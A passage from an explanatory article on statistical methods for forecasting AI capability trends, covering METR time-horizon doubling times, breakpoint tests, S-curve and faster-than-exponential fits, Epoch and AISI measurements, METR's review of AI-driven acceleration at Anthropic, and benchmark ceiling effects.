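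The horizon estimate for any single model is imprecise. Kwa wrote, in a reply to critics on METR's site, that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the estimates share some errors, but he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

More tasks can make the estimate of a single model's horizon more precise. On TH1.0, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and on TH1.1, which has about twice as many long tasks, it was 2.3 times. But more tasks do not add models or dates to the trend. METR's usual interval for a doubling time does not reflect the uncertainty from having few models, because its bootstrap resamples the tasks and attempts but keeps the same models. That interval is 107 to 161 days for models since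 2023 on TH1.1. METR published no interval for the 89-day doubling time since 2024. Kwa and colleagues did resample the models as well in a separate check on their forecast of a one-month horizon.

Kwa defends the long-run slope on the grounds that the horizons range over several orders of magnitude, so even crude measurements are enough to find the rate of improvement. A factor-of-two error at one end of the series is indeed small beside the rise since GPT-2, but it amounts to 41% of the rise during 2025. He adds that random noise in the human times made little difference to the results, and that even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

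This is a good answer for the trend Kwa was defending, of one doubling every six or seven months. It doesn't apply to a fit that starts in 2024 or 2025, because such a fit lacks the wide range that the argument depends on. Kwa and colleagues had this problem with their own exploratory series, which spanned only five doublings and had very wide error bars. Kwa also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging the speed-up in 2025 if its estimates for the longest tasks, most of which nobody has timed, are systematically too high or too low.

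## Deciding whether the trend has sped up

METR's shorter fitting windows give shorter doubling times than the whole series, but chance can produce such a difference, especially when a forecaster has looked for it. Showing that the trend has changed requires evidence that two slopes fit the data better than one, by a wider margin than noise and hindsight would produce. Statisticians call the date at which a slope changes a breakpoint.

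### Testing for a breakpoint

The simplest test compares a straight line with a bent one. The straight line is y = a + b·t, where y is the logarithm of the horizon and t is the release date. The bent line has one more term:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

Before the breakpoint τ, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ, the slope is b + c. Setting c to zero gives the straight line again, so the bent line always fits at least as well, even if the pace never changed. The improvement therefore has to be large compared with the scatter that remains. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared residuals for the straight and the bent line, and there are n points, the usual measure is

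W = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 3)),

where n − 3 allows for the bent line's three coefficients, a, b and c.

If the forecaster chose τ before seeing the data, W exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in a long series with no real change. A larger value is therefore reasonable evidence of a change. A short series needs a higher threshold, such as 5.12 for 12 points.

Most forecasters instead notice a bend on the graph and test the date where it appears. In effect, they calculate W for every possible date and keep the largest value, which will often be high by chance. The econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds for such a search in 1993 and recalculated them in 2003. When one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the 5% threshold is about 8.7. A forecaster who applied 3.84 to the date with the largest W would find a breakpoint in about 40% of series that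 have none.

Andrews's threshold holds for long series in which the explanatory variable has no trend. A doubling-time graph may have only a dozen points, and its explanatory variable is time, so 8.7 is only a rough guide. The forecaster can get a better threshold by simulating thousands of series with a single slope, the real release dates and the observed scatter, then finding the best breakpoint in each and recording W there. The threshold is the value of W that only 5% of the simulated series exceed.

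Another common method adds a penalty for every parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of a fit with k parameters and a sum of squared residuals S is

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n,

and the fit with the lower value wins. The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, c and τ. With 12 points, it wins if it cuts the squared residuals by at least 34%, whereas a threshold of 8.7 would require a cut of 49%. On a short series, BIC therefore accepts some bends that a test corrected for the search would reject.

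A forecaster can also mistake a one-time jump for a change of slope. Suppose a new training method makes one generation of models much better, and progress then continues at the old pace. A line that bends upward will fit the first few points after the jump quite well, but it will overestimate later progress. If the horizon doubles every 200 days, the next five doublings take 1,000 days. A jump of one doubling shortens that to 800 days, while doubling the slope shortens it to 500. The forecaster needs results from later models to tell the two cases apart. After a jump, those results stay on a line parallel to the old one, whereas after a change of slope they keep moving away from it.

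### Epoch's comparison of four measures

Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, looked for a speed-up by comparing how well different curves predicted later data. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures and eight curves. The curves include a single straight line, a line that may bend at a date chosen by BIC, and several curves that steepen continuously. Another option fits separate lines to reasoning models and all other models, so that both the level and the slope can differ.

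The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured how far its forecasts were from the results of the next six months. They then added one observation at a time and repeated the test until the end of the series. A curve that merely follows the noise in past data does badly on this test. They also checked whether the ranking depended on a few results by dropping single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and seeing whether another curve did best.

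| Measure | End of the data behind the first forecast | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon (TH1.1) | January 2024 | Strong |
| Index combining several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong |
| Index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark | January 2025 | None |

On the first three measures, using separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The conclusion held under four ways of choosing the data points, including one that fills in the days between record-setting releases so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

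These results are better evidence than a bend picked out by eye, but Epoch's researchers had some hindsight. They wrote in April 2026, when everyone in the field knew that reasoning models had done well, and they included a curve that treats those models separately. Testing on later data protects against overfitted coefficients, but not against choosing which curves to test when the outcome is already known. Separating out reasoning models also cannot show which change mattered, because within the same few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and to have models write out their reasoning. On any single measure, several of the steepening curves did about equally well, so Epoch gives no precise growth rate.

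WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line described its data best. Its models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. If models arrive at a steady rate, halving the length of the early period makes the standard error of its slope 2.8 times as large, because there are fewer points over a shorter span. The first WeirdML forecast also starts from January 2025, four months after o1-preview, so every forecast was fitted to data that already included months after the supposed change. The result fits both steady progress and a speed-up too small to detect in this series.

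The three measures that show a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, tested the ECI for a breakpoint using data up to December 2025. It found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. April seems too early if reasoning models caused the change, because o1-preview came out five months later. A jump in scores would explain the early date. If scores had jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then risen by 15 points a year, the new line, extended backwards, would cross the old one in April. A fit that forces the two lines to meet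 would then put the breakpoint in the spring, months before the jump. The date of a fitted breakpoint is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

### Two cyber results above the trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, keeps a separate series of time horizons for cybersecurity. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by reverse engineering a program. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The series uses the 80% horizon. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

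In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

A few new models at the end of a short series can change the slope of the whole line, so the change from 8 months to 4.7 is not a substitute for a breakpoint test. AISI recalculated the newer estimate leaving out each model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the result. This check can't detect errors that affect all the models because they were tested on the same tasks.

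AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two newest models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one. That caution is justified, because the suite has too few long tasks to measure the new models well. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The results show that both models are far above the old trend line but not how far, and a forecaster needs that distance to estimate a new slope. The two models also aren't independent evidence, because a few long tasks that happen to suit current AI would raise both results.

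Adding one model to a fitted trend can change it very little. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, and that including Mythos Preview shortened this only to 4 months. Benjamin Todd makes the same point about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and considers why it might be ahead of the trend. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of computing power for this model, which Todd infers from a price about five times higher. That would bring progress forward without making later progress faster. The pace would stay high only if something more lasting had changed, such as models learning general skills for long tasks or speeding up Anthropic's research.

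### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Outsiders see only the models that companies release, and they see them late. From August to October 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining the pace of progress. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

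The interval excludes a constant pace, but it leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models for the fit, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and METR considered most of them about equally compatible with the data. Across that range, progress that used to take 24 months would take between about 22 and 8 months. If someone chose October 2025 because the graph bends there, the interval is also too narrow because it doesn't account for picking the date from the data, which Andrews's thresholds correct for.

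The ratio depends on the old pace as well as the new one. METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a more typical pace were 20% faster, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

METR's overall conclusion drew on interviews and internal records too. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

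#### What the unreleased models added

Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

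The unreleased models raised the estimate and, Brinsa reports, also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newsletter thezvi calls that reading valid at the time, if doubtful. If it were right, the unreleased models, which came after Mythos, should have fallen on a line parallel to the old one.

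A jump may still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different selections of models. Without the smaller Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. Moving the change of slope to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from using it, raised the ratio to 1.69. These are informal fits to a few noisy scores, but they show that allowing for a jump gives a smaller change of slope from the same points. dprkay guesses that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has recently reached about twice the old one.

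#### One company or the whole field

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The ECI frontier became about twice as steep in 2024, but when nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, the speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models then held most of the records. The slope for Anthropic's models did not change at that time. It roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI, and Anthropic then took over the frontier. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration of the whole field, the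 frontier should now be rising at about four times its original pace. But a separate Epoch analysis from September 2026 shows the ECI frontier rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points Epoch had found earlier. The change at Anthropic could therefore be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

METR's findings don't rule this out. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, but better training methods can raise scores without that. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, only by October 2026. The line would be steeper after late 2025 under either account, so the slope alone can't show which is right. But the gains from a training method that a company adopts late should level off as the easy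 ones run out, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make the line steepen further.

The frontier's slope can even change without any company changing its pace. Suppose one developer steadily gains 8 points a year and a second, 7 points behind, steadily gains 15. After a year the second takes the lead, and the frontier's slope rises from 8 to 15. A breakpoint in a line of record-holders is therefore a reason to check each company's series before looking for a common cause.

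#### Anthropic's own estimates and the redacted evidence

Anthropic's public statements in the months before the report were more cautious. In August 2026 it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. These statements are broadly compatible with METR's estimate. The benchmark data give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish a pace slightly below twice the old one from a pace slightly above it. The August statement also covers only the effect of AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

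METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic had told the public too little. In a private version of the August report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

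Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The remaining evidence is mainly the AECI graph. Outsiders can compare its public part with the ordinary ECI and see that Anthropic's line became steeper in late 2025. They have to rely on METR for the share due to AI and for the judgement that no major bottleneck is likely to slow progress in the next 12 months, though METR says it is not confident about the bottlenecks.

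Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

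## Choosing between an exponential and other curves

Breakpoint tests assume exponential growth on both sides of the bend. Growth could also follow a curve that keeps steepening on a log scale, or an S-curve that levels off at a maximum. The choice of curve makes little difference to a forecast for the next few months, but it can matter more than the doubling time for a forecast several years ahead.

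### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve,

y = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where M is the maximum, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of M. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and y is almost exactly M × e^(k(t − t₀)). This is an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / k. Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives 1 − y/M. At 10% of its maximum, the S-curve is therefore 10% below the exponential it started on, which is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 doublings.

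| Share of the maximum | Distance below the original exponential (doublings) | Current doubling time, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 10 |

The 2025 points on METR's graph scatter around their fitted line by about 0.3 doublings, so a slowdown would be hard to see before the curve had passed 20% of its maximum. It is even harder to see because nobody knows the original exponential, and a line fitted to the same points would have a slightly lower slope, which hides part of the slowdown.

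A slowdown is already well advanced by the time it is obvious. A logistic curve climbs from 20% to 80% of its maximum in four times its initial doubling time. That is about 17 months at 131 days per doubling, METR's value for models since 2023.

You can also tell very little about the maximum from the early points. Suppose the newest model has a horizon of 12 hours. If the maximum is 120 hours, the model is 0.15 doublings below the original exponential, and if the maximum is 1,200 hours, it is 0.01 doublings below. Measurements uncertain by a factor of two can't separate these cases. But after five more periods equal to the original doubling time, the S-curve with the lower maximum reaches 94 hours and the one with the higher maximum reaches 293, while exponential growth from 12 hours gives 384.

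### An S-curve with its midpoint in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's horizons might already be on the flattening part of an S-curve. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per day, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. The logistic curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential.

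This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing squared errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimizes squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The two methods weight the points very differently. In minutes, predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, which METR estimated at 5.4 minutes, gives a squared error of 29. Predicting 123 minutes for GPT-5, 10% below the estimate of 137, gives a squared error of 188. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same for every model, and a prediction of zero would be an infinitely large error.

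A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models. During 2025 the horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month. A logistic curve is almost straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts that part of the curve where the 2025 models are.

The early models hardly affect the result because their errors are tiny when measured in minutes. The S-curve has to start with a doubling time of about 90 days to pass through the inflection point and also near o1's 39 minutes in December 2024. Extended back to February 2019, the curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. METR's estimate is about two seconds, which is more than ten doublings higher but a difference of only 0.03 minutes.

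METR's estimates are uncertain by roughly the same factor whether the horizon is short or long, so fitting their logarithms suits them better than fitting the raw values. A forecaster who thinks the early models are irrelevant can exclude them openly by choosing a later start date.

#### The implied maximum and what happened next

Ge and colleagues do not state the maximum of their S-curve, but we can work it out from the inflection date, when a logistic curve is at half its maximum. The nearest models before and after that date were o3 and Grok 4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, lists METR's estimates for them as 92 and 110 minutes. Half the maximum was therefore about 100 minutes, and the maximum about 200 minutes.

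Seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had published a higher estimate of 289 minutes for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. That estimate alone was not enough to refute the S-curve, because its confidence interval extended down to 109 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 provided much stronger evidence within weeks. Its estimated horizon of about 12 hours was more than three times the implied maximum, and even the lower end of the interval Cotra gives, 318 minutes, was above that maximum. The change to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the implied maximum by the same percentage gives 310 minutes, which is still just below the interval.

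By November 2026, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A 40-hour week is 12 times the implied maximum. That factor is approximate because both figures come from METR's newest suite, but no plausible difference between suites would reduce a working week to three hours.

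The later results rule out an S-curve with a maximum near 200 minutes, but not one with a much higher maximum. A forecaster can always refit the curve to new data and move the maximum up. A plateau forecast is therefore easier to check if it includes the predicted maximum as well as the inflection date.

### Several S-curves in a row

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for why progress might look exponential and then stop. They split a model's ability into two parts, what the base model can do and what training in reasoning adds, and multiplied them:

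h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-curve over time. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The parameters γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. The researchers fitted this formula to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, whereas they fitted their simple S-curve only to the horizons METR had already calculated.

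The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. When the researchers replaced both S-curves with exponentials, the typical error on past horizons rose from 14 to 54 minutes.

That difference is not strong evidence of a coming plateau. The second inflection point was four months away when the paper appeared, and the data included only about 14 months of reasoning models. An S-curve's maximum is very hard to estimate before the curve reaches its midpoint. The assumption that each part levels off also guarantees a plateau, so the data could affect only its date and height.

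Ge and colleagues prove a more general result about multiplying S-curves. Suppose several technologies each follow an S-curve, their inflection points are evenly spaced, and total ability is the product of them all. Until one levels off, their growth rates add together and the total grows exponentially. Each technology that levels off stops contributing to the growth rate. With four equally fast technologies, the doubling time of the total lengthens to 1.33, 2 and 4 times its original value as the first three level off, and growth ends when the fourth levels off.

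On a logarithmic axis, this total keeps bending downwards. The line stays straight only if new technologies start contributing as the old ones level off. The reasoning term in the two-part formula works this way, leaving the horizon unchanged at first and eventually multiplying it by 1 + γ₂. If a new technology arrived every 18 months and each one eventually multiplied the horizon by eight, the horizon would gain three doublings every 18 months, for an average doubling time of six months, even though every technology levelled off.

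A slowdown in one method therefore need not end the trend. An exponential forecast assumes that further advances will come about as often, and be about as large, as past ones. Ge and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they note that more are not guaranteed. If more do come, the end of easy gains from reinforcement learning would slow growth only to its earlier pace, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts.

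The flattening had not appeared by November 2026. Horizons had reached a working week, about twice what METR's long-run trend implied for the end of the year. They had therefore grown faster than the exponential that Ge and colleagues considered too optimistic. The two-part fit, which is below that exponential from July, was even less accurate.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged all the curves on the data used to fit them, gave their own formula more parameters than METR's, and compared curves fitted by different methods, which they say is not a fair comparison. They also acknowledge that they had not validated their assumption that the two parts multiply, and that they left out other sources of progress. They present both the plateau and continued exponential growth as plausible. In their conclusion they are less careful, and call the increase "not exponential; instead, it is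 plateauing or possibly linear".

They also argue that METR had ruled out an early plateau on the basis of an S-curve with an inflection point far in the future. In the current version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues make the more modest claim that the first part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential and that, with no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

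### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss tested the choice of curve more evenly in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used a method from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. He modeled each task's difficulty as depending on its length plus a random amount. He then fitted four different curves for ability over time to the same TH1.1 results.

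On this scale, a straight line for ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic adds a term that makes growth speed up. The power law can bend in either direction, and the saturating curve is an S-curve. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and he concluded that the four curves fit equally well.

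Moss calculated when each curve would reach a horizon of one month and one of 125 years, and the forecasts were far apart. He took the 125-year figure from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, as a possible requirement for an AI that could fully automate coding.

| Curve for ability | Parameters | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
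| Linear (exponential horizon) | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

*Dates are the averages of Moss's estimates.*

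The differences between rows are more useful than the dates. Moss's exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028. Applying its doubling time to METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, with a month counted as 167 hours, gives a date one year earlier.

For the one-month horizon, the exponential and quadratic forecasts are 10 months apart. For the 125-year horizon, they are more than two and a half years apart, and their intervals overlap only from June 2031 to March 2032. Each interval is conditional on its curve being correct. A forecaster who reports only the exponential's interval leaves out most of the dates that an equally good fit supports, and the chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

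Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite horizon at a fixed date. This kind of analysis starts with the researcher's range of plausible dates, which the data then narrow or shift. Here the data hardly changed the range, so the choice of starting range determined the result.

Kwa replied that METR had data going back to 2019 and guessed that most of the curves would fit the earlier trend badly. He expected the exponential and a slightly faster power law to fit best. Moss then added the older models, which brought the scores even closer together, to within about 3 points. The older models also introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss had not tried a line with a breakpoint, so his comparison leaves out one of the main explanations for the data since 2019.

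### Faster than exponential

Kwa and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the horizon to outgrow any exponential eventually. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) with at least a 50% chance of success on every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential never becomes infinite, so they reason that if such a system ever arrives, the long-term trend must be faster than exponential. They add that an infinite horizon does not mean unlimited ability, because the system need only match people on tasks of any length.

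One simple way to get an infinite horizon at a finite date is to make each doubling faster than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

Suppose the first doubling takes time T and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before it. When r equals 1, growth is exponential and n doublings take n × T. When r is below 1, growth is faster than exponential, and infinitely many doublings would take a total time of T / (1 − r). When r is above 1, growth is slower than exponential.

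Small changes in r greatly change distant forecasts. A horizon of 125 working years is about 15.5 doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. If the first doubling takes 131 days, the dates for reaching it are as follows.

| Length of each doubling relative to the one before (r) | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | October 2028 |
| 0.95 | October 2029 |
| 1.00 | June 2031 |
| 1.05 | January 2034 |
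| 1.10 | January 2038 |

At r = 0.90, the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029, only eight months after it reaches 125 years.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model is more elaborate but has a similar parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the previous one. Kwa, writing on METR's site, says there is a good case for eventual faster-than-exponential growth. But he warns that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

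The data can't establish whether r is slightly below 1, because the effect is small over the first few doublings. If each doubling took 95% as long as the one before (r = 0.95), the doublings in the second half of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 15% shorter than those in the first half. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends roughly 20% either side of the estimate. At the same rate, the doubling time would fall by about half over 13 doublings. METR's doubling times have shortened by about that much since 2019, but a single change in 2024 would also explain this.

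The argument from AGI also doesn't establish timing. It implies that growth must steepen before a system with an infinite horizon appears, but the steepening could start years earlier or only shortly before. It also gives no reason to expect such a system by any particular date.

A stronger reason to expect early steepening is that AI may speed up its own development. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time left until they reached one month. METR's later finding that most of Anthropic's speed-up was due to AI fits this. But if the pace doubles once and then stays constant, growth is still exponential, and the graph shows a steeper straight line on a log scale. Growth is faster than exponential only if the pace keeps rising, and a year of data from one company isn't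 enough to establish that.

The faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a prominent forecast, overshot early. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 42 minutes according to Kwa's reply to Moss, about 2.5 doublings below the curve. This is evidence against that curve's specific values, but a curve that steepened later or more gently could still fit the data.

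Ramez Naam raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026. He compares the *AI 2027* curve and extrapolations of METR's graph with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on the company's real research work grew much more slowly than in either forecast. The data suggest that a forecast of automated research should not assume that growth in the horizon on real work will speed up whenever growth in the horizon on tests does. They do not show that METR's own trend slowed, because OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's.

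### METR's case for two parameters

METR's exponential has only two parameters, a starting level and a slope. Besides the S-curve, Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, which in simplified form is

log h = a + b × e^(ct).

When c is close to zero, e^(ct) is almost 1 + ct, so the double exponential can match any straight line almost exactly. It can also bend to follow the points more closely, and Kwa and colleagues expected this flexibility to fit noise because there were so few frontier models. They also considered random-growth models from economics, in which a quantity can grow to infinity. These often give very wide ranges, which they thought might be appropriate for a long-term forecast. But they preferred to describe the possible causes of a change without estimating each one's effect, which was beyond the scope of their paper.

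The S-curve of Ge and colleagues shows the risk METR wanted to avoid. With one extra parameter, it fit past horizons very closely, but the next few models passed its maximum. For a forecast of a few doublings, the simple line is a sensible default. But Moss's results show that we can't forecast ten or fifteen doublings just by preferring the curve with fewer parameters, since the extra parameter changes the forecast most over that range.

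For those distances, a forecaster can give each curve a weight and combine the resulting dates. Moss gives the example of someone who believes in faster-than-exponential growth and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. Because the curves fit equally well, the weights have to come from views about what causes the growth. One such cause is computing power. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to 2025, and they doubt that it can grow by many more factors of ten within five years. They expect this limit to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, though better algorithms would make up part of the loss. A forecaster who agrees should give more weight to curves that bend downwards, and one who expects AI to take over most AI research should give more to curves that steepen.

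## When the test runs out of hard tasks

A bend at the end of a doubling-time graph can come from the test or from the AI models. Every test has a hardest task, and models that can nearly do it are difficult to measure. This distortion, called a ceiling effect, can make progress look slower or faster than it is. A percentage score flattens as it approaches 100%, even if ability keeps rising. A time horizon has no maximum, but estimates near the length of the longest tasks are very noisy and tend to be too high.

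### Scores that cannot pass 100%

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch released the set in July 2025. The record later reached 48%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. The score doubled more than three times between 5% and 48%. After that it could double only once more, however capable later models became. A forecaster who plotted these scores on a logarithmic axis would see a plateau caused by the test's 100% maximum.

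Converting scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved, can stretch the top of the range. The three scores become −2.9, −0.1 and +3.7, so the second step is larger than the first. Another step as large as the second would raise the score from 97.6% to 99.9%, a gain of about two percentage points. The corrected set could hardly measure such a gain because it has 43 problems, each worth 2.3 points. The last step is also hard to interpret because correcting faulty problems can raise scores without any change in the models.

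Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%, or a very good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%. A benchmark can only compare models that score in between, which was one reason for combining many benchmarks into the ECI. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* applies this to forecasts, noting that a slowdown in scores near 100% doesn't imply a slowdown in ability.

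### Why a time horizon has no maximum

As Lee explains, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, to bracket the model's ability. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the formula allows that length to fall outside the range of the tasks tested. If a model succeeded at every attempt, a longer horizon would always fit the results better, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. A few failures make it finite, but its value then depends heavily on those failures.

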